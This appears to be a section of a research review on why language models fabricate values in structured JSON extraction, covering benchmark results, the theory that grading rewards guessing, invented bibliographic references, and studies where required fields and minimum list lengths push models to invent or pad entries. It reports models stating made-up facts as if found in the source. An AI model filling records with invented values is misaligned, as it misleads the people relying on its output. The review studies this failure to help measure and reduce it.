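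Validity drops similarly in the web-scraping logs of Brach and colleagues, which cover many more schemas. Of the 93,695 logged records they published, 96.5 percent met their schemas. That share fell from 98 to 20 percent once a schema had seven or more levels of nesting, and to about 65 percent once it had 200 or more field names. But GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 87 percent of these records, so the thresholds mostly reflect that model's performance.

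Some newer models can handle large schemas. Brach and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 on 2,761 test pages, where 98 percent of its records were valid at seven or more levels and 90 percent at 200 or more field names. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues included 35 documents whose schemas have more than 150 leaf fields in their July 2026 test. GPT-5.5, working inside the coding agent Codex, returned a record for all 35 and scored above 80 percent, while Gemini 3.5 Flash returned none. The documents differ from those of Ferguson and colleagues.

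### What the human check found

In the ScrapeGraphAI-100k check, the researchers changed 272 of the 858 values in GPT-5-nano's records, or about a third, added 23 values and removed 44. The annotators replaced unsupported values with null, filled in values the model had missed, and replaced paraphrases with the page's own wording. Some of the 272 changed values were therefore right in substance, but Brach and colleagues do not say how many.

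The check probably also missed errors because the annotators started from the model's draft, and people who correct a draft tend to leave doubtful entries alone. Brach and colleagues acknowledge that this ties the gold records to GPT-5-nano. It also makes their comparison with newer models hard to interpret. GPT-5-nano scored 0.64 for its values, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.6 and 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the two newer models lost points whenever they worded a correct answer differently from the draft. ScrapeGraphAI funded the study, and three of the four authors are co-founders or employees of the company.

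Brach and colleagues avoided the problem of the draft in a larger comparison between the records in the logs and new ones that GPT-5-nano wrote for the same pages. Of the shared values, 74 percent differed. Many of the differences were trivial, such as "NA" in one record and null in the other. But in 29 percent of the differing values, one record had a value where the other indicated there was none. In about another 19 percent, the two records gave different facts, such as different dates or people, according to a language model that judged a sample.

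These are roughly 22 and 14 percent of all the values compared. In most of these cases at least one of the two records must be wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. Brach and colleagues have not checked the judge's labels against human ones, so the 14 percent is a rough estimate.

### Whole records and newer models

A company that wants to process invoices without human review needs every value in a record to be right. If each of a record's n values is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole record is right with probability pⁿ. At 95 percent per value, a record with 7 values is entirely right 70 percent of the time, and one with 50 values 8 percent of the time.

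LLMStructBench, by Tenckhoff and colleagues, tests models on 995 short emails in five scenarios, with about five to nine values per record. The best open model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.96 but got only about half of the records completely right. GPT-4o, the reference model from 2024, did the same. Over 96 percent of the imperfect records from these two models had at least one wrong value, while missing field names were very rare.

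When Tenckhoff and colleagues kept the schema in the prompt and also enforced it through the software, the number of outright failures across the models fell from 1,597 to 18. The number of completely correct records fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646, while the count of wrong values and surplus fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Part of that increase came from records that had previously failed and now had values to score.

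Here too, a value counted as wrong may be correct but worded differently. The support tickets include a free-text description of the problem, and a record counts as completely correct only if it is an exact match. F1 gives partial credit for similar strings, which is one reason it is so much higher.

Several tests from about mid-2026 onward used stronger models than earlier tests did. *RealDocBench* (2026) asks 1,356 questions about documents from regulated industries, with 3,742 values to fill in. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) uses 100 artificial documents with an average of 1,441 values each. The table compares the results of these newer tests with the earlier ones.

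| Test | Model | Score for values | Entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, text | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 52.6% of records |
| Singh and colleagues, scanned documents | Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 11.3% of records |
| Tenckhoff and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 96%, with partial credit | 52% of records |
| *RealDocBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 87.1% of questions |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 61% of documents |
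| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 59% of documents |

The last two rows don't fit the formula pⁿ. With more than a thousand values per document, independent errors would leave almost no document perfect. But errors come in clusters, because one misreading can make many values wrong. One artificial document lists fund holdings followed by several amendments, with a note that a certain kind of amendment replaces everything before it. A model that overlooks the last such amendment gets 308 of the 3,986 values wrong. In a broadcasting report, missing one cap makes 21 of the 35 totals wrong.

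Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately made the documents difficult, so the 61 percent is not a forecast for ordinary paperwork. They made a task harder when it proved too easy for a group of trial systems, and some of the same systems were then evaluated on the final test. Opus 5.5 worked as a coding agent with up to three hours per document. With a limit of 30 minutes, it would have got 51 documents perfect instead of 61. Both this benchmark and the July one come from LlamaIndex, whose own extraction product placed third in November and first in July.

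The July test used 370 documents, mostly real or closely modelled on real ones, and may be closer to normal work. GPT-5.5 scored 93.6 percent in Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 percent in Claude Code, a similar agent, but returned no record for 34 documents. Dividing its score by the share of documents for which it returned a record gives about 96 percent, though those documents may have been easier. For many of the real documents, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues accepted a value as the right answer when several extraction systems agreed on it, so an error that all of those systems shared would count as correct.

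### Wrong values and made-up values

Most of these scores count invented values and other errors alike. In the list of fund holdings, a model that overlooks the last amendment reports 181,170 for one company instead of the correct 164,865. Both numbers are in the document, so the model didn't invent the wrong one, but it loses as many points as a model that made up a number.

Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues describe inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on densely printed forms, but they score such a value as an ordinary miss. Neither their main results nor the headline results of Singh, Ferguson, Tenckhoff and their colleagues include a fabrication rate for blank fields. A buyer comparing the leading models by these scores can't tell whether a model behaves like A or like B.

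For lists, precision and recall give a partial measure of how often valid records hold wrong values. On documents of more than 50 pages in the July test, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7 percent but a recall of only 26.5 percent. Most of what it returned was right, and it scored only 27.9 percent on those documents mainly because it stopped before the end of long lists. The score alone could wrongly suggest that the model invents nearly everything.

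*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the opposite pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test used 750 images of templated documents, with fields such as the bank, the date and the check number. Sonnet returned 304 correct dates and 686 incorrect ones, for a precision of 31 percent and a recall of 99 percent. Since it missed almost none of the true dates, nearly all of the 686 were extra dates rather than replacements for correct ones. Invalid JSON did not cause these errors. A score like value accuracy, which covers only the paths in the gold record, could have missed most of the extra dates. The counts don't show whether Sonnet invented them or copied other dates from the page.

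## Why models guess values they do not know

A language model will often write something plausible when the answer is in neither its prompt nor its training data. The best-known explanation is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They argue that the first stage of training produces some errors even if the training text has none, and that later training and testing reward guessing. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

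### Telling true statements from false ones

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues simplify this by treating every possible output as either valid or an error and assuming that the training text contains only valid statements. They then imagine a test of telling valid statements from errors, in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random.

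Any language model can take this test. If |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of errors, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let err_iiv be the share of wrong verdicts (iiv stands for "is it valid") and err the share of errors in the model's own output. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does.

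The bound follows from the two ways of failing the test:

- The model may accept a share *a* of the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a share *a* of the model's output.
- The model may reject a share *b* of the valid text. If δ is small, about a share *b* of the model's own output also lies below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, and the rest must be errors.

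Adding the two gives err ≥ a + b − |V|/|E| − δ. Half the test is valid and half is false, so err_iiv is (a + b)/2, which gives the factor of 2.

Take a `date_of_birth` field with 365 possible dates. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the model has learned the dates of 80 percent of the people it will be asked about and has seen nothing on the other 20 percent. For those it gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects their true dates along with the false ones. That makes a = 0, b = 0.2 and err_iiv = 0.1. With perfect calibration,

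err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.19

The actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or just under 20 percent.

The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" for the unfamiliar people, but if the training text always gives a date, those answers don't match the text. In the example, δ rises to 0.2 and the bound falls below zero, so it no longer implies any errors. Pretraining pushes δ back toward zero, because a model that can rescale its probabilities can predict the text better whenever δ is not zero. The argument therefore applies to *base models*, which have only been through pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the wider claim that all language models must hallucinate, since a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

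### Facts that appear only once

A method devised by Alan Turing can estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training text, even though nobody knows exactly which ones. Suppose the text mentions birthdays ten times: six times for Einstein, twice for a local politician and once each for two other people. Two of the ten mentions are of a birthday that appears only once, so the method estimates a 20 percent chance that the next mention will be of someone new.

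Kalai and colleagues call this share the *singleton rate*, sr. For arbitrary facts, where one person's birthday gives no clue to another's, they prove that with at least 99 percent probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, at least 18 percent of the answers are errors. With only a million examples the guarantee drops to about 8 percent. An earlier version of the theory, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), did not include prompts or "I don't know" answers.

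In the theorem, the number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many facts the model has never seen. This does not mean that models forget whatever they see once, and a model with perfect memory would get those facts right. The theorem also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as it comes up in the training text. A company that asks about its own staff is far from meeting that assumption. Marta Oduya's employee ID, which a model filled in as "KT418C" in the earlier support ticket, probably never appeared in any training text.

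Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on actual records with six fields: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They trained simple models that choose each field based only on the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared once in training rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false records rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Calibration also got worse, which fits with the error rate staying well below the share of such facts.

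They found an effect in the same direction in small T5 and GPT-2 models, older transformers that they trained further on synthetic biographies. They also made models deliberately overconfident about some facts by repeating a few of the training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5 percent of the examples late in training cut hallucination by about 40 percent. Late repetition made GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and only early repetition helped them. The experiments support a link between rare facts and invented values, but they used models far weaker than current ones. The paper lists Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory being tested, as its reviewers, identifying them by initials and employer.

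### Grading that rewards guesses

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give useful answers. In this stage, they could teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability q of being right scores q points on average, so even guessing a birthday at random (q = 1/365) has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero.

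"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while one could give partial credit. Value accuracy also gives no credit for a null when the gold record has a value, whereas a made-up string has some chance of being right.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. A guess with probability q of being right then earns q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if q is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it has more than a 90 percent chance of being right.

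This part of the argument is less secure than the mathematics of pretraining. It shows that a model trained to maximize such scores should guess, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in today's models comes from those scores. The paper's most direct evidence is a pair of charts showing that the probabilities GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, gave on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

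Models also repeat familiar human misconceptions, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, so not every wrong answer is a guess. A model that has read the same mistake many times may give it a high probability, so a confidence target would not necessarily stop the model from repeating it. *I-CALM* (2026) builds on the idea of rewarding abstention but leaves the model unchanged, which would suit developers who cannot retrain it.

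### Invented references

A bibliographic reference is a record with standard fields, such as author, year, journal and DOI (the identifier that publishers register for a paper). A model without a search tool has to write these values from memory, and researchers can check them against public databases.

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to list five papers on each of 20 computing topics as JSON. Niimi told the model to leave a field blank if it was unsure, but 19 of the 100 papers it listed did not exist. For the 81 real papers, the records were more accurate when the paper had more citations, and were nearly verbatim above about 1,000 citations. In one record of a real paper, the title, year and first author were right, but most of the co-authors were wrong.

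Citation counts only approximate how often a reference appears in the training text, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction for rare facts. It is also not unique to GPT-4.1. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test with 1,000 records in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also made up references.

Two much larger audits followed in early 2026:

- Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models, most of them from 2025, for references in a strict JSON format. About 91 percent of the replies were well-formed, but half of the 331,809 references in them were invalid. The rate ran from 14 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Claude Sonnet 4 produced perfect JSON every time and invented 22 percent of its references, while GPT-5 invented 51 percent.
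- Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 references from ten models. The rate of invented ones ran from 11 percent for GPT-5-mini to 57 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than the older Haiku 3.5. In a sample of 75 references marked as invented, 8 turned out to be real, so the rates are somewhat too high.

Both audits found that models invented a larger share of recent references than of older ones. In the first, the share of invalid references rose from 28 percent for those dated 2000 to 99 percent for those dated 2025. Recent papers have had less time to appear in other texts, and some came out after the models' training data ended. Naser found that all ten models did worse when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones. He reports invention rates of 74 and 55 percent, but his models invented only 42 percent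 of all their references, so those two figures must cover a different set and are less reliable than the direction of the difference.

The models in Naser's audit invented references only when asked for them. When he asked about the same topics without requesting sources, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formatted reference. Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked for a fixed number of references each time, which may have made invention more likely. They also checked only titles, so a reference with a real title passed even if its authors or year were wrong.

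Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference in BibTeX, with web search turned on. The models got 83.6 percent of the fields right, but only 50.9 percent of the references were entirely correct. Most of the errors were omissions, with 10.1 percent of the fields missing and 1.8 percent fabricated. BibTeX lets a model leave a field out.

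Fields with no pattern were the hardest. Issue numbers were right 72 percent of the time and DOIs 76 percent, compared with 88 percent for years. The 91 percent score for authors overstates accuracy because it required only the first author's surname, which was in the prompt. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname, the score fell to about 80 percent. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found a similar contrast in an older model, GPT-4o. Among its references to real papers, 36 percent of the DOIs were wrong, compared with 15 percent of the author lists.

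A model can fabricate few records and still make mistakes in many. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version of the chatbot on orthopaedic guidelines. The chatbot made up 195 of 2,736 references (7 percent), but fewer than half of the references were correct in every field.

### Asking for more facts than exist

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) examined what models do when they run out of facts, using older models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The researchers asked for 25 answers to each of 95 questions that had at most 15 correct answers. For example, they asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five.

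The models usually listed correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repeated themselves. Within the Pythia family, where all models had the same training data, larger models gave more correct answers and repeated themselves less, but they also invented more. This made their errors harder to catch, because a program can detect a repeated list entry more easily than a plausible invented one.

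When Ivgi and colleagues removed the number 25 from the prompt, larger Pythia models still invented more items than smaller ones, an average of 6.2 compared with 2.9, so the number did not cause all of the invention. When they told models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all the models with instruction training invented more items than before. Choosing tokens more randomly reduced repetition in Pythia-12B but increased invention.

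These results cover lists of general knowledge, not full records, but many records contain lists. They also suggest that telling a model in the prompt to be sure of its answers does little to prevent guessing, at least for models of that generation.

### When the right value is in the source

A model can also write the wrong value when the right one is in its input. One suspected reason is that what it learned in training overrides the input. For example, if a contract names a company's new director, the model might fill in the better-known former one.

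Rao and Callison-Burch come closest to measuring this in records. The models they tested got 93 percent of the fields right for popular papers but only 65 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. They conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. In the 49 cases where GPT-5 did not search, it got 85 percent of the fields right, and 48 of those papers were popular, which gives this conclusion some support.

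But web search may also work less well for recent papers. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 60 percent for those from 2025 to 35 percent for those from 2026. Both groups came after the model's reported training cut-off of October 2024, so memory can't explain the drop, which Rao and Callison-Burch attribute to slow indexing by search engines. Their test also doesn't establish that the pages the models read contained the right value. A direct test would change a well-known fact in a document and check whether the model extracts the new value or the familiar one. None of the extraction benchmarks discussed above reports such a test.

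Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, looked inside models that had the answer in their prompts. Their study is about reading structured input, not writing records. They flattened parts of a film database into lines such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001" and asked questions about them. The main experiment used 5,000 questions and Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023. They computed two signals for each answer:

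- *Structural Shortcut Reliance* (SSR) concerns attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens as it computes the next one. It is the attention on the few facts that link the question to the answer, minus the attention on all the other facts.
- *Semantic Alignment Score* (SAS) compares the model's internal representation of the answer with its representations of the supporting facts. It is high when the answer closely resembles at least one of them.

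Wrong answers had a higher SSR and a lower SAS on average. Each signal alone was only weakly related to whether an answer was wrong, but the two together were more informative. The model was wrong 5 percent of the time when SSR was low and SAS was high, and 22 percent of the time when both were low. On 2,000 questions about tables, however, it was wrong between 81 and 88 percent of the time regardless of the signals, so they separated right answers from wrong ones much less well.

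Li, Han and colleagues also used the film questions to train a detector on the two signals. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, was 0.83 for Llama 2 7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B. The best comparison method reached 0.69 for Llama. The detector caught about half of Llama's wrong answers, and 56 percent of the answers it flagged were wrong. One obstacle to using it is that the researchers identified the linking facts by tracing a path to the correct answer, and a user would not have that answer.

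They interpret low SAS as a sign that the model is falling back on memory. That is possible, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and they did not test models larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Which causes have evidence from records

Surveys list many more causes. Alansari and Luqman group them by stage of development, from collecting data to using the finished model, and give examples mainly from prose. Some of these causes probably apply to records too, but they haven't been tested there. For example, a model trained only to continue correct text may be unprepared for its own mistakes, so one wrong field leads to others. Testing this would require inserting a wrong value early in a record and counting how many later fields change.

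The table sets the main causes from the survey against the experiments described in this section.

| Stage | Proposed cause | Evidence from records or lists |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Facts that are rare in the training text | Records: Miao and Kearns varied rarity directly; Niimi used citation counts |
| Data | Knowledge that is out of date | Indirect: more errors in recent references, which are also rarer |
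| Data | Common misconceptions, conflicting sources, social bias | None; carried over from prose |
| Architecture | Attention spread too thinly over long inputs | None for writing records; Li, Han and colleagues studied attention in reading |
| Pretraining | Early mistakes that lead to later ones | None; carried over from prose |
| Fine-tuning | Training to answer beyond what the model has learned | Lists: Ivgi and colleagues found more invention after instruction training |
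| Evaluation | Scores that reward guessing or miss false content | None; the case rests on theory |
| Use | Random choice of tokens | Lists: Ivgi and colleagues |
| Use | Vague prompts | None; carried over from prose |

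## Required fields and minimum counts as a cause of fabrication

Training and grading can encourage a model to guess, but a schema can also leave it no valid alternative. In the support ticket, the model must choose a `severity` even if the email gives no hint of one, and must list at least one entry in `affected_systems` even if the email names no system. OpenAI warns developers that its models always try to follow the schema and may therefore hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema.

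Two studies from the second half of 2026 measured the effect of such rules. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked thirteen models questions that the input could not answer and varied only the format of the reply. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave models real documents and a minimum list length that often exceeded the number of items to extract.

### One question in three formats

Usman used two kinds of input. In one, the model received a social media post with, for example, 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people were reacting. In the other, it received a customer support ticket with details such as the priority and call length, but the message body contained only a note that nobody had transcribed the call. The model had to describe the customer's mood and complaints. Any definite answer to either task is a fabrication.

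Each model answered in three formats:

- **Prose.** The model writes two to four sentences and can simply state that the information is missing.
- **JSON with escape values.** An *escape value* is an allowed entry that lets the model record that the answer is not there. Every enum accepted "insufficient_evidence", and every string and list accepted null.
- **JSON with required fields.** The model has to fill in an enum for sentiment, a list with a minimum length and a representative quote. None of these fields has an escape value.

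A program scored the JSON by checking whether the fields held definite values or escape values. Another language model scored the prose. It agreed with a second judge on 93 percent of the answers, though agreement was more modest after allowing for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61). Usman attributes any difference between the prose and JSON results to the format alone, since the input and the question stay the same. This is mostly fair, but the scoring method also changes.

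The table gives the share of answers to the social media question that contained a fabrication. The first nine models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except those for Claude Opus in the JSON formats, which come from 53 each.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
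| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (mostly broke the format) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (broke the format) |

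GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. It fabricated once in 40 prose answers, never when escape values were available, and every time with required fields. In one record it reported that opinion was mixed and listed three themes from replies it never received. Its other answers show that it could detect the missing information, so a lack of ability doesn't explain these fabrications.

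The open models provide weaker evidence that the format causes fabrication. All nine fabricated every time with required fields, but they also fabricated in an average of 91 percent of their prose answers. Only Gemma 4 e4B had a prose rate low enough to rise much. Usman's general claim that the form itself causes hallucination therefore depends heavily on GPT-5.5.

Escape values helped few of the nine open models. Gemma 4 26B fabricated in 60 percent of trials with escape values and 88 percent in prose, while the other eight fabricated in 92 to 100 percent. Usman's claim that all nine ignored the escape values is therefore slightly too strong.

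These samples are large enough to establish a change from 2 to 100 percent, but too small to establish a difference between, say, 92 and 98 percent. The 40 posts come from templates, so they vary less than 40 posts from real users would. Usman tested only two domains, both in English.

### Enums, strings and lists

The support tickets show which fields GPT-5.5 fabricated. Across 20 tickets without a transcript, it again made nothing up in prose or with escape values, and fabricated something in every record with required fields. The counts for each field were very different:

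| Required field | Type | Records with a fabricated value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Enum | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | String | 0 of 20 |

On one ticket with a high priority and three earlier contacts, the model reported that the customer was "frustrated". It wrote in the quote field that no quote was available, which it could do because the field was a string rather than an enum. The paper's abstract states that GPT-5.5 quoted customers it had never heard, but by these counts it invented no customer quotes.

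Usman concludes that fabrication concentrates in enums and in lists with a minimum length, because neither has room for a disclaimer. The evidence on enums is strong for this model. The conclusion about lists is doubtful, since the model invented complaints in only 3 of 20 records, and a list of strings can include a disclaimer as an entry.

If this pattern holds for the IT ticket, GPT-5.5 would probably write something like "not provided" for a missing `employee_id` but guess a missing `severity`. Other models may invent missing string values more often.

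### Models that broke the format

In all 40 trials with required fields for the social media posts, Claude Haiku did not produce the record and explained in prose that it could not fill the fields honestly. Claude Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. Claude Sonnet usually filled in the fields, and it fabricated in 90 percent of trials.

On the tickets without transcripts, none of the three Claude models fabricated anything in any format. Haiku and Sonnet answered all 20 required-field prompts in prose. Opus returned valid JSON with its own fields, one giving the status as insufficient data and another giving the reason. When the tickets included a transcript, all four closed models filled every field correctly, so the Claude models did not reject the schema in general.

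Usman points out that a program expecting a record would treat a prose answer as a crash. Still, a crash is easier to notice than a false sentiment, and a program could read and log Opus's reason. Claude's refusals also depended on the schema being only in the prompt. Usman did not test the closed models with schema-enforcing software, which could block a prose reply.

Usman argues from the Claude results that resistance to such schemas comes from training, not size. The smallest model refused, the middle one fabricated and the largest mostly refused. This rules out a simple trend with size among these three models, but it isn't evidence about their training. The models are also different versions (4.5, 4.6 and 4.8), and Usman ran them through a coding tool that may add hidden instructions.

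It is also hard to explain why Sonnet's results differ so much between the two domains. Usman suggests that safety training may lead Sonnet to treat inventing a customer's words as worse than describing a crowd. Usman also mentions that a request for a customer's exact words could make it more obvious that the words are missing. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A company can't safely assume that a model which leaves one kind of form blank will do the same with another. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers whose models call other software, Haiku models may infer missing parameters, while Opus asks for clarification when it needs to. This is nearly the opposite of what a developer would expect from Haiku's refusals in PhantomFill.

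### Telling the model not to guess

A developer might keep the schema and add a warning to the prompt. Usman tried this by telling the model not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no data on reactions. In an earlier version of the prose task, this instruction cut fabrication from 39 to 4 percent.

When fields were required, the intervention made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, which fabricated every time. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100 percent to zero, but only because it returned null in every field, which broke the schema. Opus rarely fabricated either way.

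Usman ran only ten trials per model with this instruction. Ten fabrications in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72 percent, so the instruction may have helped a little. The result is still plausible, because a model can't follow the instruction when the enum has no escape value. OpenAI recommends a similar line in the prompt, telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence when the input doesn't fit the task, but this works only if the schema allows those answers.

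### Escape values under enforcement

Usman also ran five of the open models with constrained decoding, so they could not avoid the schema by answering in prose. Without escape values, 98 to 100 percent of the records contained fabrications. This figure is weak evidence about the models, because the software blocked every honest answer in the sentiment field.

In the version with escape values, the software allowed "insufficient_evidence" in the enums and null in the strings and lists, but all five models fabricated in every record. Usman counted 203 records in which the models could have used an escape value. They used one 12 times for the level of controversy and never for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction.

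In a typical case, a record gave the sentiment as positive, listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody had written, and then marked the controversy as "insufficient_evidence". Usman infers that the models recognize the option but avoid using it when it would mean not giving an answer.

Twelve cases, nine of them from one model, Qwen2.5 7B, are weak evidence for that conclusion. A simpler explanation is that the models gave "insufficient_evidence" a low probability in most fields. If the sentiment field came first, the model also generated the later fields from text that included "positive", which may have made further invention more likely. Changing the order of the fields or reading the token probabilities would help separate these explanations, but Usman reports neither test. The experiment does show that models don't always use an escape value when one is allowed.

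### Minimum counts on real documents

PhantomFill's inputs contain no answer, so they can't show what happens when a document contains some of what the schema requires. Barali and Paudel tested this case in October 2026 with 558 documents from nine annotated datasets, including emails, receipts, job advertisements, meeting transcripts and medical case reports. Each document had between zero and six true items, such as the requests in an email.

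The study ran eight open models with 0.8 to 32 billion parameters on local hardware. The prompt asked for all the items, and the schema set a minimum of one, three or five items. In some runs the schema was only in the prompt, so the model could return a shorter list. In others, software enforced the minimum. The study preregistered its main comparisons, which prevented the most striking ones from being chosen afterwards.

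In one example, an email asks its recipient to estimate how much time they will spend on certain legal matters. That is its only request, but the schema required three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, then a sentence explaining that the accounting group knew the figure would be a guess, then "Thanks, Alan". The last two entries are text from the email, but neither is a request.

The next table covers minimums of three and five. A list counts as too long if its entries, excluding repeats and placeholders such as "N/A", outnumber the true items in the document. The first column of figures includes only documents with fewer items than the minimum.

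| What the model received | Lists that were too long | True items left out |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Maximum in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| Minimum in the schema | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| The same, plus a line saying that fewer is fine | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Minimum enforced by software | 90.1% | 8.6% |
| The same, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |
| "Up to" a number, in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% |
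| "Exactly" a number, in the instruction | 50.9% | 21.6% |

About a third of the lists were too long even without a stated minimum, because models make ordinary extraction errors. Showing a minimum raised that share by about 21 percentage points and added an average of 0.62 entries to each list. Raising the minimum from three to five for the same document added another 0.61 entries per list.

All but the two smallest of the eight models clearly wrote longer lists when given a minimum count. The smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, and the scoring program counted those answers as empty lists. With that model excluded, setting a minimum raised the share of lists that were too long from 35.0 to 59.8 percent.

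The effect also appeared in larger open models that Barali and Paudel accessed through hosted services, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3. They tested no closed models, but in PhantomFill, GPT-5.5 invented complaints in only 3 of 20 tickets, so some closed models may pad their lists less.

Minimums of three and five are also rare in practice. Barali and Paudel examined 9,542 public schemas and found that 7.7 percent required at least one entry in a list of strings or objects, while 0.3 percent required two or more. Their results for a minimum of one are therefore more relevant to most developers. On 105 documents with no true items, models returned at least one entry 34.9 percent of the time with no minimum, 42.3 percent when the schema showed a minimum of one, and 82.4 percent when software enforced that minimum. The ticket schema's `affected_systems` field also has a minimum of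 one.

### Padding with real text

When the model was shown a minimum count, a program that matched entries to documents classified 63 percent of the extra entries as real text of the wrong kind, such as Alan's sign-off, 30 percent as invented, and most of the rest as fragments of true items. The program often misjudged which entries were invented, and correcting for this with 400 hand-labelled entries lowers the invented share to about 23 percent. When software enforced the minimum, real text of the wrong kind rose to 80 percent of the extra entries.

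One defence is to check that each entry appears word for word in the source. This check caught nearly all the invented entries, but 46.6 percent of the extra entries passed it when the minimum was shown, and 65.6 percent passed when the minimum was enforced. It also rejected about a fifth of the correct entries across all the tests, because some models reword what they extract.

Most of these errors are therefore misplaced source text, as in the audits by Han and colleagues and by Qian. PhantomFill's inputs contained nothing suitable to copy, so its models had to make something up. The two studies suggest that when the source can't satisfy a rule, models copy related text if there is any nearby and otherwise invent something. No study has yet varied the amount of related text while keeping everything else the same.

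Every list entry in Barali and Paudel's test was a single string, but each item on an invoice has several fields. A model that adds a nonexistent item to an invoice would also have to make up a name, a quantity and a price, so it could fabricate more than their figures indicate.

### Whether the model is only following instructions

A model that returns three entries when the schema requires three has, in one sense, followed its instructions. Barali and Paudel accept that this partly explains the fabrication. Their prompt contained two conflicting demands, since a model given an email with just one request can't list all the requests and list at least three without making some up.

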